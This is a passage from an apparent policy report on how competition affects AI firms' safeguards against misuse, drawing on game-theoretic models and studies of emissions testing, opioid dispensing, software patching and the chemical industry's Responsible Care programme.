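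Choi and colleagues' result about waiting probably applies best to misuse. A firm can't easily simulate every criminal who will try its system, so it learns a good deal from watching what people do with a rival's. It may therefore be willing to let the rival release a risky capability first. The paper's introduction lists malicious use among the risks of AI, but its model includes no misuser who chooses between suppliers.

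The other models also leave out the misuser's choice of supplier. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, only the winner's system can cause the disaster. But misusers can use every supplier's system at once and look for the most careless supplier, so a firm in fourth place can undo much of a careful leader's work.

### Displacement between two firms

In a hypothetical example, two firms each face 100 attempts at misuse, and each successful attempt does one unit of harm. A firm's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts. Of the misusers it blocks, 80 percent try the other firm once and the rest give up.

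If neither firm has safeguards, all 200 attempts succeed. If one firm adopts them, it blocks 90 attempts, but 72 of those misusers move to the other firm and succeed there. In total, 182 attempts succeed, including the other firm's own 100 and the 10 that the first firm's safeguards missed. If both firms have safeguards, each blocks 90 of its original misusers and 72 of those move to the other firm, which blocks nine-tenths of them.

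| Firms with safeguards | Successful attempts | Prevented by the latest adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | |
| One | 182 | 18 |
| Both | 34.4 | 147.6 |

The second firm to adopt safeguards prevents about eight times as much harm as the first, although their safeguards are the same. Anyone who judged safeguards by the first firm's effect on total harm would conclude that they barely work.

Now suppose that safeguards cost a firm 20 units, including sales lost through false refusals. The firm's choice depends on which harm it has to pay for. It might bear a share of all the harm, because the public and lawmakers blame the whole industry, or a share of only the harm traced to its own system. The table gives the firm's total cost in each case.

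| This firm | Other firm | Bears 25% of all harm | Bears 13% of all harm | Bears 25% of harm traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polices | Polices | 28.6 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Does not police | Polices | 45.5 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
| Polices | Does not police | 65.5 | 43.7 | 22.5 |
| Does not police | Does not police | 50.0 | 26.0 | 25.0 |

When each firm bears 25 percent of all harm, it does best to match its rival. Policing cuts a firm's cost from 45.5 to 28.6 if its rival also polices, but raises it from 50 to 65.5 if the rival doesn't. The outcome is therefore stable if both firms police or if neither does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, because each firm will police if it is sure the other will.

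At 13 percent, a firm does better by not policing, whatever its rival does. Not policing saves it 0.8 units if the rival polices and nearly 18 if the rival doesn't. Yet both firms would be better off if both policed, losing 24.5 units each, than if neither did, losing 26 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone doesn't solve it, because a firm that was certain its rival would police would still choose not to.

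The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* applies the same distinction to two sides racing to build AI far more capable than people. If the winner is unlikely to lose control of its system, each side wants to build regardless of what the other does. Above a certain probability of losing control, each would rather stop if the other stops too. That threshold is 10 percent if a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. An agreement to stop then doesn't strictly need punishments, but each side must be able to verify that the other has stopped. In the misuse example, the share of the harm that a firm bears plays the same role as the probability of disaster in the race.

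With these numbers, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma only if each bears between about 12.1 and 13.6 percent of the harm. Below that range, the firms don't gain even if both police, although policing would spare the public 165.6 units of harm for 40 units of cost. Above it, they play the assurance game, however much of the harm they bear. This is because displacement takes away most of the first adopter's benefit and increases the second adopter's. If blocked misusers gave up instead, each firm's safeguards would prevent 90 units of harm whatever the other firm did, and a firm that bore 25 percent of the harm would police alone, because it would save 22.5 units by spending 20.

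A firm can then induce its rival to adopt safeguards by adopting them first. At 25 percent of all harm, a firm that irrevocably adopts safeguards raises the rival's gain from adopting them from 4.5 units to 36.9. The rival follows, and the first firm's cost is 28.6 instead of 50. At 13 percent, the rival's gain rises only to 19.2, just short of the cost of adopting, so the rival doesn't follow and the first firm is left with a cost of 43.7. This commitment works by sending misusers to the rival, whereas the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe works by relieving the pressure on rivals. Both depend on rivals believing that the firm won't reverse its decision.

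Firms behave differently when each is blamed for the misuse of its own system. A firm that polices alone cuts the harm through its system from 100 to 10. If it bears 25 percent of that harm, it saves 22.5 units, enough to cover the cost, although total harm falls by only 18. Most of the misuse it blocks moves to its rival, which now has 172 successful attempts on its system and an even stronger reason to adopt safeguards. Each firm blocks misusers to protect itself, and the public benefits once both have done so.

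### A third supplier without safeguards

Suppose misusers can also use an open-weight model that is as capable as the two firms' models but has no safeguards, and every blocked misuser who moves on goes to it. One policing firm still reduces successful attempts from 200 to 182. But the second firm now prevents only another 18, leaving 164, because its safeguards no longer block the misusers who leave the first.

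This eliminates the assurance game. A firm that bears 25 percent of all harm pays 20 units to police and saves 4.5, whatever the other firm does. If both police, each pays 20 to save 9. At 13 percent the prisoner's dilemma disappears as well, because the firms would no longer gain by both policing. Not policing is also better for the public, since safeguards costing 40 units would prevent only 36 units of harm. A commitment by one firm no longer gives its rival more reason to police, because the misusers it blocks don't move to the rival.

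If people blame each firm only for harm traced to its own system, both firms still police misuse, because doing so saves each firm 22.5 units at a cost of 20. They could truthfully report that they had blocked 180 attempts, but 144 of those would have succeeded elsewhere. The leading firms can therefore enforce their rules strongly while public safety barely improves.

The third supplier matters less if its model is worse. Suppose that only one in ten displaced attempts succeeds on it, and that misusers prefer the better models while one of them remains unguarded. With both firms policing, 34.4 attempts succeed, the same as if the third supplier didn't exist, and both of the original games apply again. A weak model hinders misusers about as much as a rival's safeguards would. Policing by the leading firms is thus most useful against misuse that requires capabilities only their models have.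 It may accomplish little against simple frauds that an old open-weight model can handle.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect open-weight developers to close such gaps within months. Even a delay of a few months can be worthwhile if defenders use it, for example to repair the software weaknesses that a new model could find. It helps little against misuse that nobody is preparing to defend against. The 80 percent displacement rate is also only an assumption. Some misusers are lazy, know of only one product or lack the skill to run their own model, and the first firm's safeguards become more valuable with each one who gives up instead of switching to another model.

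### Shared reputation

A firm bears part of the harm done through a rival's system only if someone holds it responsible for the rival's failure. Barnett and King (2008) write in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they judge both by the latest scandal, and that regulators may also find it easier to treat a whole industry alike. For example, the American government couldn't establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up.

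Barnett and King looked for this effect in the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each of 92 industrial accidents from 1980 to 2000, they measured how far other firms' shares departed from their expected value in the following five days. Until the end of 1984, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Then a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For the next five years, an average accident anywhere in the industry cost the other firms about 1.1 percent. By comparison, an average accident from 1980 to 2000 cost the firm responsible 1.4 percent.

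The industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which obliged members to tell neighbouring communities about the risks of their plants. After it began, the loss that one firm's accident caused other firms became negligible. Much else changed over those years, and accidents explain only a tiny part of the movement in share prices. Barnett and King tested whether investors were just forgetting Bhopal and found that the passing of time didn't account for the result. They also found that the damage shrank specifically when the accident happened at a member firm, which makes a general change of mood less likely to be the explanation.

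Members paid for the programme, yet they were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident. A company could save money by staying out and still benefit from the calmer public mood. Barnett and King could not establish why firms joined anyway. One suggestion is that large chemical companies could press their suppliers to join, since chemical companies buy much of what they need from one another. An AI firm can't put that kind of pressure on a competitor that sells it nothing.

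A firm that shares a reputation with its rivals has good reason to want them to police misuse. In the two-firm example, a firm that already polices and bears 25 percent of all harm saves 36.9 units if its rival also adopts safeguards, so it would gain even by paying the rival's entire bill of 20. If the firm bears 13 percent, the rival's adoption is worth 19.2 units to it, and the rival would lose only 0.8 by adopting. A fine of one unit for holding out would therefore keep both firms policing once both had started. But a firm that expected its rival to hold out would also hold out unless the fine rose to about 18 units.

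Traceable blame weakens this interest in a rival's discipline. In the last column of the larger table, a firm that polices misuse loses 22.5 if its rival is lax and 24.3 if its rival polices too, because a lax rival absorbs misusers who might otherwise come back. The firm has a reason to police its own users and a small reason to prefer that its rival doesn't. Policy that makes misuse easier to trace could therefore improve each firm's safeguards while reducing its willingness to help or press other firms to improve theirs.

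Both kinds of blame probably exist in AI. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it, so any blame tends to fall on AI in general. Investigators can connect a break-in to one firm's accounts more easily if the firm keeps records and publishes what it finds. This openness benefits the public, but it also shifts blame from the industry to the firm that published.

Shared blame can also lead an industry to improve its image instead of its conduct. Barnett and King think that Responsible Care worked mostly through outreach, since earlier research had found that its members didn't cut pollution any faster than other firms. Plant tours and quick, coordinated answers after an accident reassured people whether or not accidents became rarer. An AI industry with a bad reputation could likewise spend on joint lobbying or advertising instead of reducing misuse, unless the people it wants to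 reassure can check whether misuse has fallen.

### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues set out what makes firms more likely to hold back together. A firm chooses by comparing two averages. One is what it can expect if it behaves responsibly, weighing the chance that its rival does the same against the chance that it doesn't. The other is what it can expect if it cuts corners. They derive five conditions that favour responsibility:

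- high trust, meaning confidence that the other firm will cooperate
- shared upside, or a large gain when both cooperate
- low exposure, or a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone
- low advantage, or little to gain by cutting corners while the other cooperates
- shared downside, or a bad result for both when neither cooperates

In the misuse example, at 25 percent of all harm, a firm that polices gains 16.9 units if its rival also polices and loses 15.5 if its rival does not. It should therefore police if it thinks the rival is at least 48 percent likely to do so. If a government threatens to fine each firm 10 units when neither polices, the loss from policing alone, compared with joining a lax rival, drops to 5.5 units. The firm then needs to be only 25 percent confident that its rival will police. The threat increases the shared downside, and the government may never have to carry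 it out.

Askell and colleagues note that trust can also build on itself, because a firm that learns its rival trusts it more should trust the rival more in return, but that suspicion spreads in the same way. They expect cooperation to be easier when firms deal with each other repeatedly, since a firm that cheats can suffer for it later. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small advantage from cheating may then decide who leads. Firms can cooperate on safety while still competing on price and quality.

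Real firms also choose how much policing to do, not just whether to do any. They can hire three investigators or 30. Askell and colleagues concede that a rival may be unable to tell whether a firm is keeping its side of an agreement. A competitor can test a firm's refusals and classifiers by opening an account and trying some malicious requests, but it can't see how many alerts the firm's staff ignore. Fudenberg and Koh's result about secrecy suggests that an agreement would hold better for refusals and classifiers than for the handling of alerts.

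### The race to the top

A firm might go first even without an agreement if its good conduct earned it something that a careless rival could not get. This is the idea behind the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes, in which a company demonstrates that responsible conduct can work and "market-like forces" push its competitors to copy it. He distinguishes this from a sprint to finish a safe system before a careless rival finishes a dangerous one.

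He thinks this influence comes mainly from recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and sometimes from customers and the media. He also expects other firms to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public accounts of risk to improve society's oversight of the industry. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

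In the two-firm example, a firm that bears 25 percent of all harm loses 15.5 units by policing alone. If better recruits and more loyal customers were worth more than that, it would police first, and its rival would then follow for its own reasons. If published techniques cut the cost of safeguards from 20 units to 4, the same firm would police alone without any such reward, because doing so would save it 4.5 units. If each firm bore only 13 percent of the harm and safeguards still cost 20 units, the first firm would need a reward of nearly 18 units, but its follower would need only 0.8. So a modest fear of losing recruits could make rivals copy a practice once someone else has paid to introduce it.

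Amodei accepts that his strategy contains a tension. The leading company can do the most to raise other companies' standards, but by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves little. This doesn't directly contradict Amodei, because Gan's model omits competition for recruits and leaves customers out of the laboratories' final payoff. But it suggests that the strategy depends mostly on rivals imitating the leader, since they otherwise have too little reason to slow down.

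The race-to-the-top argument is weaker for misuse than for safety in general. Customers want a model that doesn't delete their files or leak their data, so a firm can win business by offering one. Safeguards against misuse protect strangers, and customers notice them mostly when the model refuses a harmless request. Some customers even work to avoid these safeguards, as the platform behind the chikungunya request did when it built a way around Claude's blocks. A race to the top will reduce misuse only if enough buyers and employees care about protecting strangers and can tell which firms do so.

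Employees seem the more likely of the two to care, but recruits can compare only what firms make public. A published policy on biological weapons is easy to read before accepting a job, and the danger it addresses might affect the recruit too. Recruits can't easily find out how many investigators a firm has working on romance scams, which are also unlikely to affect them. Competition for staff would therefore tend to improve visible safeguards against the most frightening kinds of misuse, and do less to protect victims of ordinary fraud.

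## Statistical studies of markets where firms police their customers

Economic models can explain why competition might make a firm stricter or laxer, but they don't measure how strong each effect is. Economists have measured these effects in older markets where a firm earns money from customers it is supposed to turn away. The closest parallels to AI are garages that test cars for pollution and pharmacies that dispense addictive painkillers.

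### Emissions tests

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions. A garage earns little from the test, which has a fixed price of about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. It earns much more from repairs, and a driver whose car fails may take the next repair to another garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year. A mechanic can keep these customers by cheating, for example by erasing the fault codes in the car's computer before the test.

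Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so one more rival leads a garage to pass about one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the fifth or sixth rival.

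Busy neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways, so the link could have another cause. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked whether the link was stronger where cheating was easier or more profitable.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per additional rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars built 1996–2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars built 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Garages open for more than a year | +0.073 |
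| Garages open for a year or less | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

The comparison by car age is the most convincing. Erasing the fault codes also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car with too many incomplete checks fails. The rules allow two incomplete checks for cars built before 2001 but only one for newer cars, so the trick works better on older cars. Competition raised the pass rate only for older cars. If the cause were something else, such as better mechanics in busy areas, newer cars should have benefited too. New garages, which have few regular customers, responded to competition four times as strongly as established ones. Owners of luxury cars, who are less likely to switch garages, got no extra leniency.

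Another check, which is weaker than it looks, uses garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Nearby garages shouldn't affect these fleet garages, but the estimates imply that their pass rates were about 0.8 percentage points lower for each neighbour. Crowding evidently doesn't raise pass rates by itself, but fleet garages in crowded areas must differ from other fleet garages in some way that the study doesn't capture. Bennett and colleagues concede that their main result may not be causal, because the amount of competition in an area isn't random.

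They estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is only about 2 percent of the roughly two million failures in the data, but it is probably an underestimate, since drivers will travel much further than 0.2 miles to find a lenient garage.

Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million roadworthiness tests in Sweden from 2010 to 2015. They found that more competition led to more lenient inspections, even though Sweden regulates its inspection firms heavily and designed the market to reduce their incentive to break the rules. They used instrumental variables, a method that considers only changes in competition with an outside cause. If that cause affected pass rates only through competition, the result is harder to attribute to where inspection firms choose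 to open.

The same thing can happen when the customers are large companies. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn of credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to rate their bonds. After a third agency entered the market, ratings rose and became less accurate.

### Opioids in independent and chain pharmacies

American pharmacists must check that customers want opioid painkillers for a genuine medical purpose. But a pharmacy also earns money when it fills a forged prescription, or one of several that a customer has collected from different doctors. Using data on orders from 2006 to 2012, Janssen and Zhang (2023) found in *Retail pharmacies and drug diversion during the opioid epidemic* that independent pharmacies dispensed 39.1 percent more opioids than chain pharmacies, and 60.5 percent more of the painkiller OxyContin.

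Independent pharmacies might have dispensed more OxyContin than chains because they had more patients in pain, so Janssen and Zhang used a change in the drug to separate medical use from misuse. In August 2010 the manufacturer replaced OxyContin with a pill that users couldn't crush to get the whole dose at once. The new pill worked just as well for patients and cost the same, but misusers wanted it less. OxyContin dispensing by independents then fell by about 20 percent relative to chains. The fall was 33 percent for 80-milligram pills, which people misused most, but only 7.5 percent for other strengths, according to the *Online Appendix for Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*. Janssen and Zhang conclude that non-medical demand explains at least a third of the gap in OxyContin dispensing between independents and chains. Their 2020 working paper, *Retail Pharmacies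 and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*, had put the share at half.

A few pharmacies account for much of this difference. Without the 1 percent of pharmacies that dispensed the most OxyContin per local resident, the relative fall after the new pill arrived shrinks from about 20 percent to 10 percent. Without the top 5 percent, it shrinks to 5 percent. Many independents may therefore have been about as careful as the chains.

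The working paper also follows 371 independent pharmacies that joined a chain. Their dispensing fell by 31.7 percent for all opioids and by 43 percent for OxyContin, although the shops and their surroundings stayed the same. The main weakness is that chains choose which pharmacies to buy, and might prefer those whose opioid sales were about to fall anyway. Before the takeover, however, sales at the acquired pharmacies didn't differ noticeably from those at other independents, which makes this less likely. The fall also doesn't measure how much misuse stopped, because a customer refused by the new owner could try elsewhere. *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* (Gui, Qin and Xiao, 2025) finds that aggressive crackdowns on pharmacies push many misusers to the black market.

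The evidence on competition between pharmacies is weaker than the evidence on ownership. In Janssen and Zhang's working paper, which measures opioids by the equivalent weight of morphine, one more rival within a mile raised an independent's OxyContin sales by less than 0.2 grams a month, when the average pharmacy dispensed about 27 grams. The paper also follows the same pharmacies over time. Before the new pill arrived, each new rival reduced a chain pharmacy's OxyContin sales by about 1.3 grams a month, but an independent's by only 0.2 grams. Afterwards, each new rival reduced a chain's sales by 0.2 grams and an independent's by 0.7. This suggests that independents had been making up for lost patients by selling to misusers, until the new pill put those buyers off. But with both periods combined, new rivals reduced sales more at independents than at chains, so the result depends heavily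 on how one divides the data.

Two later studies suggest that competition matters more than these small numbers imply. Diaz-Campo and Bradford (2025), in *Pharmacy Market Structure and the Opioid Epidemic*, used customers' travel patterns to identify which pharmacies compete with each other, then measured how much a few firms dominate each market. An increase of one standard deviation in that measure, a typical difference between markets, was associated with 15.5 percent fewer opioid deaths. Places with many competing pharmacies may also differ in other ways that affect overdoses, such as how many residents were already addicted.

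*Supply-Side Opioid Restrictions and the Retail Pharmacy Market* examines state laws against "pill mills", clinics that prescribe opioids with little scrutiny. The laws reduced pharmacies' sales most in highly competitive areas and at standalone pharmacies, which suggests these pharmacies had depended most on the clinics' customers. Pharmacies across the border in states without such a law gained sales.

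### What a chain stands to lose

The chains could be cautious because a scandal at one shop can damage thousands of others that share its brand. Regulators and journalists also watch large companies more closely. Janssen told Pallister, of Singapore Management University's research office, that he and Zhang couldn't be "super sure" why independents dispensed more.

A famous brand can't fully explain why chains and independents behaved differently. In the online appendix, independents with four or more shops behaved much more like chains than smaller independents did, yet a local business with four shops has little national reputation to protect. In the published paper, Janssen and Zhang point instead to competitive pressure and to whether the pharmacist owns the shop. An owner keeps the profit from a doubtful sale, while an employee risks their job for little gain.

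Chains can also look up a customer's purchases at all their branches, which makes it easier to spot someone with several prescriptions. But the gap between independents and chains barely narrowed when four states required all pharmacies to check a shared database, so lack of information doesn't seem to be the main reason for it.

The chains were careful only by comparison, and what they had to lose wasn't enough to make them police their customers well. They dispensed more than half of all prescription opioids in these years, and Chiu, Wong and colleagues (2023) note in *Retail chain pharmacy opioid dispensing practices from 1997 to 2020* that the chains were found in lawsuits to have played a crucial role in the epidemic. Company documents released through litigation show that CVS, Walgreens, Walmart and others repeatedly failed to use safeguards, according to NASCSA's *Documents highlight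 role of pharmacies in driving opioid epidemic* (2022). Pain News Network's *Walgreens Joins CVS in Fighting DOJ Opioid Lawsuits* reports that the US Justice Department has accused Walgreens of knowingly filling millions of prescriptions without a legitimate purpose since 2012, and has made nearly identical claims against CVS.

Stricter checks also drove away some genuine patients. A 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 pain patients ranked CVS and Walgreens as the hardest places to get an opioid prescription filled. Pain News Network's *Walgreens and CVS Rated ‘Most Difficult’ for Opioid Prescriptions* quotes a patient who left Walgreens for an independent pharmacy because the pharmacist kept demanding a note from a specialist. The outlet campaigns for pain patients and doesn't measure how many of them switched. Still, the complaint resembles that of an honest biologist whose questions an AI model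 refuses to answer. An independent pharmacy that accepts such patients may be lax or may be better at recognising genuine need, and sales figures alone don't show which.

### Customers who want protection

Competition can have the opposite effect when customers want the firm to be careful. Software companies often share the same security flaw, for example because they use the same code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, measured competition by the number of companies that shared a flaw, and quality by how long each took to release a repair, or patch. They found that more competition was associated with faster patching. Customers want known flaws in their software fixed, and they can see when a competing software company has already fixed its own.

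Companies in other markets also affected patching if they shared the flaw. Since these companies can't take each other's customers, competition for sales can't explain that part of the result. Attackers may learn where to look from the first company's patch, which would put pressure on the others to patch too. The study's main weakness is that widely shared flaws may also be more serious or better publicised, and companies might patch those faster even without rivals.

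Web browsers are a counterexample. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) analysed about a decade of security patches and found that browser makers patched flaws faster when fewer firms dominated the market, though the effect was weaker when the firm itself was too dominant. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so a firm can't charge more for a safer one. Users may want security but not notice which browser patches its flaws first. There are only a few major browsers, so one company's change of policy could influence the result.

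Competition seems to deter corporate misconduct in general, according to a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023). Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but only if they faced competition. Firms under competitive pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Such a study can count only misconduct that comes to light, and competition may also make firms better at hiding it.

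These findings and those from the garages can both be true. Customers can punish a firm for misconduct they dislike and know about, and competition makes the punishment harsher because they can go elsewhere. But a driver with a polluting car benefits from a dishonest test, so competition lets that driver take their business to a garage that cheats.

The number of firms alone doesn't determine whether misconduct occurs either. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. An AI firm might therefore refuse to produce sexual images of children even under strong competition, but be tempted to relax its checks on advertising copy that could be part of a fraud.

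### Where AI misuse fits

Theft of a customer's account is the kind of AI misuse most like a software flaw. When an attacker used a stolen key to run Claude for three weeks, the victim was a paying customer who wanted Anthropic to stop the misuse. Competition should encourage firms to prevent such thefts, at least if customers can compare how well each firm prevents them.

Fraud is closer to the emissions tests, because a fraudster will prefer whichever firm asks the fewest questions. But many drivers can gain from a lenient garage, whereas few AI customers are fraudsters, so an AI firm can lose all of its fraudsters without losing much revenue. False refusals put more pressure on the firm to loosen its checks. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a fraudster, and a safeguard stops every fraudster but also wrongly blocks one honest customer in 100. The safeguard then blocks about ten honest customers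 for each fraudster. Those honest customers may move to a firm with looser checks, as some pain patients did, even though they don't want fraud to succeed.

Corporate buyers want some safeguards and resist others. A bank that puts an AI chatbot on its website wants to stop visitors from getting the chatbot to produce abuse or reveal account details, and might pay more for a model that prevents this. The bank gains nothing when the same AI firm investigates a romance scam run by another customer. A drug company may want strong protection for its own data but few blocks on questions about toxins.

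Whether competition rewards care also depends on who can see a violation. Anyone can check the date of a software patch. It is much harder to link polluted air to the garage that passed a car, so New York State has to audit garages to catch cheating. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109. The federal government had records of every pharmacy's opioid orders while the epidemic grew, but the public saw them only after *The Washington Post* won a court case. AI firms likewise hold the records of what their users do, and customers and regulators see mostly what the firms choose to publish.

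Like a pharmacy chain, a large AI company has many honest customers and a valuable name to protect. A start-up with few customers is more like the new garages, and may be more willing to attract users with loose rules. The pharmacy results also suggest looking closely at the worst suppliers, because a few firms can serve a large share of the misusers even if the industry behaves well on average.

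### Limits of the comparison

The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI. New York's garages can't compete on the price of an emissions test, so leniency is one of the few ways they can attract customers. AI firms can also compete on price, speed and ability, which probably makes leniency less important. But a garage that cheats breaks the law and can lose its licence, while an AI firm can often loosen a safeguard legally. That could make competition more harmful in AI than in emissions testing.

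A mechanic who erases fault codes usually knows that the car should fail the test, but some of what looks like leniency in an AI firm may be uncertainty about a user's intent. A garage can also bend the rules for one good customer, while an AI firm applies the same classifier to millions of users and would have to loosen the safeguard for everyone or give that customer special access.

The studies also measure averages over many small violations. If one more competitor let 1 percent more fraud through, the public would suffer slightly more fraud. The average matters much less for biological weapons, because a single supplier that helps the wrong person once could be enough to enable an attack.

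## Industry programmes for safer operations: chemicals and nuclear power

An industry can try to regulate itself by writing rules for its members and enforcing them. Chemical companies and nuclear power operators both did this after accidents turned the public against them. The chemical programme seems to have done little to reduce pollution. The nuclear programme has a much better reputation, but its effect is harder to measure.

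### Why firms join and why they might cheat

Firms sometimes regulate themselves to head off stricter government rules. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how this can work. People who want a new law have to organise and lobby for it, which takes time and money. If firms clean up enough beforehand, the further benefits of a law may not be worth a campaign.

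Firms can be expected to do more voluntarily when their critics are better organised, because those critics can campaign for a law at lower cost. For example, a pollution law might be worth $30 million to the people living near some factories, and a campaign for it might cost them $10 million. If the factories voluntarily provide slightly more than $20 million of that benefit, the neighbours no longer gain by campaigning. If the campaign would cost only $2 million, the factories have to provide more than $28 million. Maxwell and colleagues found that growing membership of conservation groups led firms to cut their releases of toxic chemicals.

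But firms that do nothing also benefit when the government drops a planned law, and Nash points out that they can benefit from a trade association's lobbying without joining it. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* suggests that most firms may therefore comply voluntarily only if somebody coerces the few that would otherwise free-ride.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe two further problems. If an association can't keep bad firms out, those firms may join to disguise their poor records, which economists call adverse selection. If it can't observe what its members do, they may adopt the rules on paper and skip the expensive work, which is a form of moral hazard. Membership can also protect a careless firm, because the firm can argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice.

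An association could threaten to punish such members, but antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. Some scholars think gentler pressure can be enough. A chief executive may be ashamed to lag behind others, managers may come to share the programme's values, and firms may teach each other ways to cut both pollution and costs.

### Responsible Care

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 to improve its members' conduct and image. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had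 adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

Every member of the American association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities for companies to carry out but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each company chose its own target. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

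Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association offered help to companies that seemed slow, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox tested whether this gentle approach worked. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

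King and Lenox used the yearly reports on toxic releases that plants must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, giving more weight to a chemical if companies must report smaller spills of it as emergencies. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same industry that year.

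Large firms, well-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to join. These firms probably had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Some of them may have joined for honest reasons, since they had the most to learn.

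After joining the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the usual variation in firms' yearly progress. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself before and after joining or leaving. But few firms joined or left during the period, so this stricter test relied on little data.

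King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly reductions in emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully from the start, and so appeared to pollute more than they did, or they may have already made the easy cuts.

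The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even though the programme had contributed nothing to it. Only a comparison with non-members could reveal this, and King and Lenox could make one because the law required both groups to publish the same data.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for firms choosing whether to join the programme. It would look less effective than it is if companies joined to get help because they expected trouble cutting their pollution, and more effective if the companies that joined were about to cut their pollution anyway.

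Their method relies partly on the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing else has changed there. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so membership offset about four years of those cuts.

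That estimate may exaggerate the harm. A company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest work to Louisiana, and the estimate would then wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the programme. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no effect on average, and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee in only some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

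The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite research finding that joining reduced accidents between 1988 and 2001. Their own analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no significant benefit, perhaps because other companies had caught up. They also suggest that safety requirements are in a plant's own interest. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its staff, whereas steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that explains the difference, the programme worked best where companies already had a reason to be careful.

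### Adding outside inspectors

The programme's early checks on its members were weak. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About one in ten answered all nine, according to figures from Li and colleagues. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these weren't audits. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

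In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent outsiders. From 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate and renew it every three years. The Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at the university where Lenox taught, reported on the critical research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the article, the association responded that it had modernised its management system and added a security programme with outside verification.

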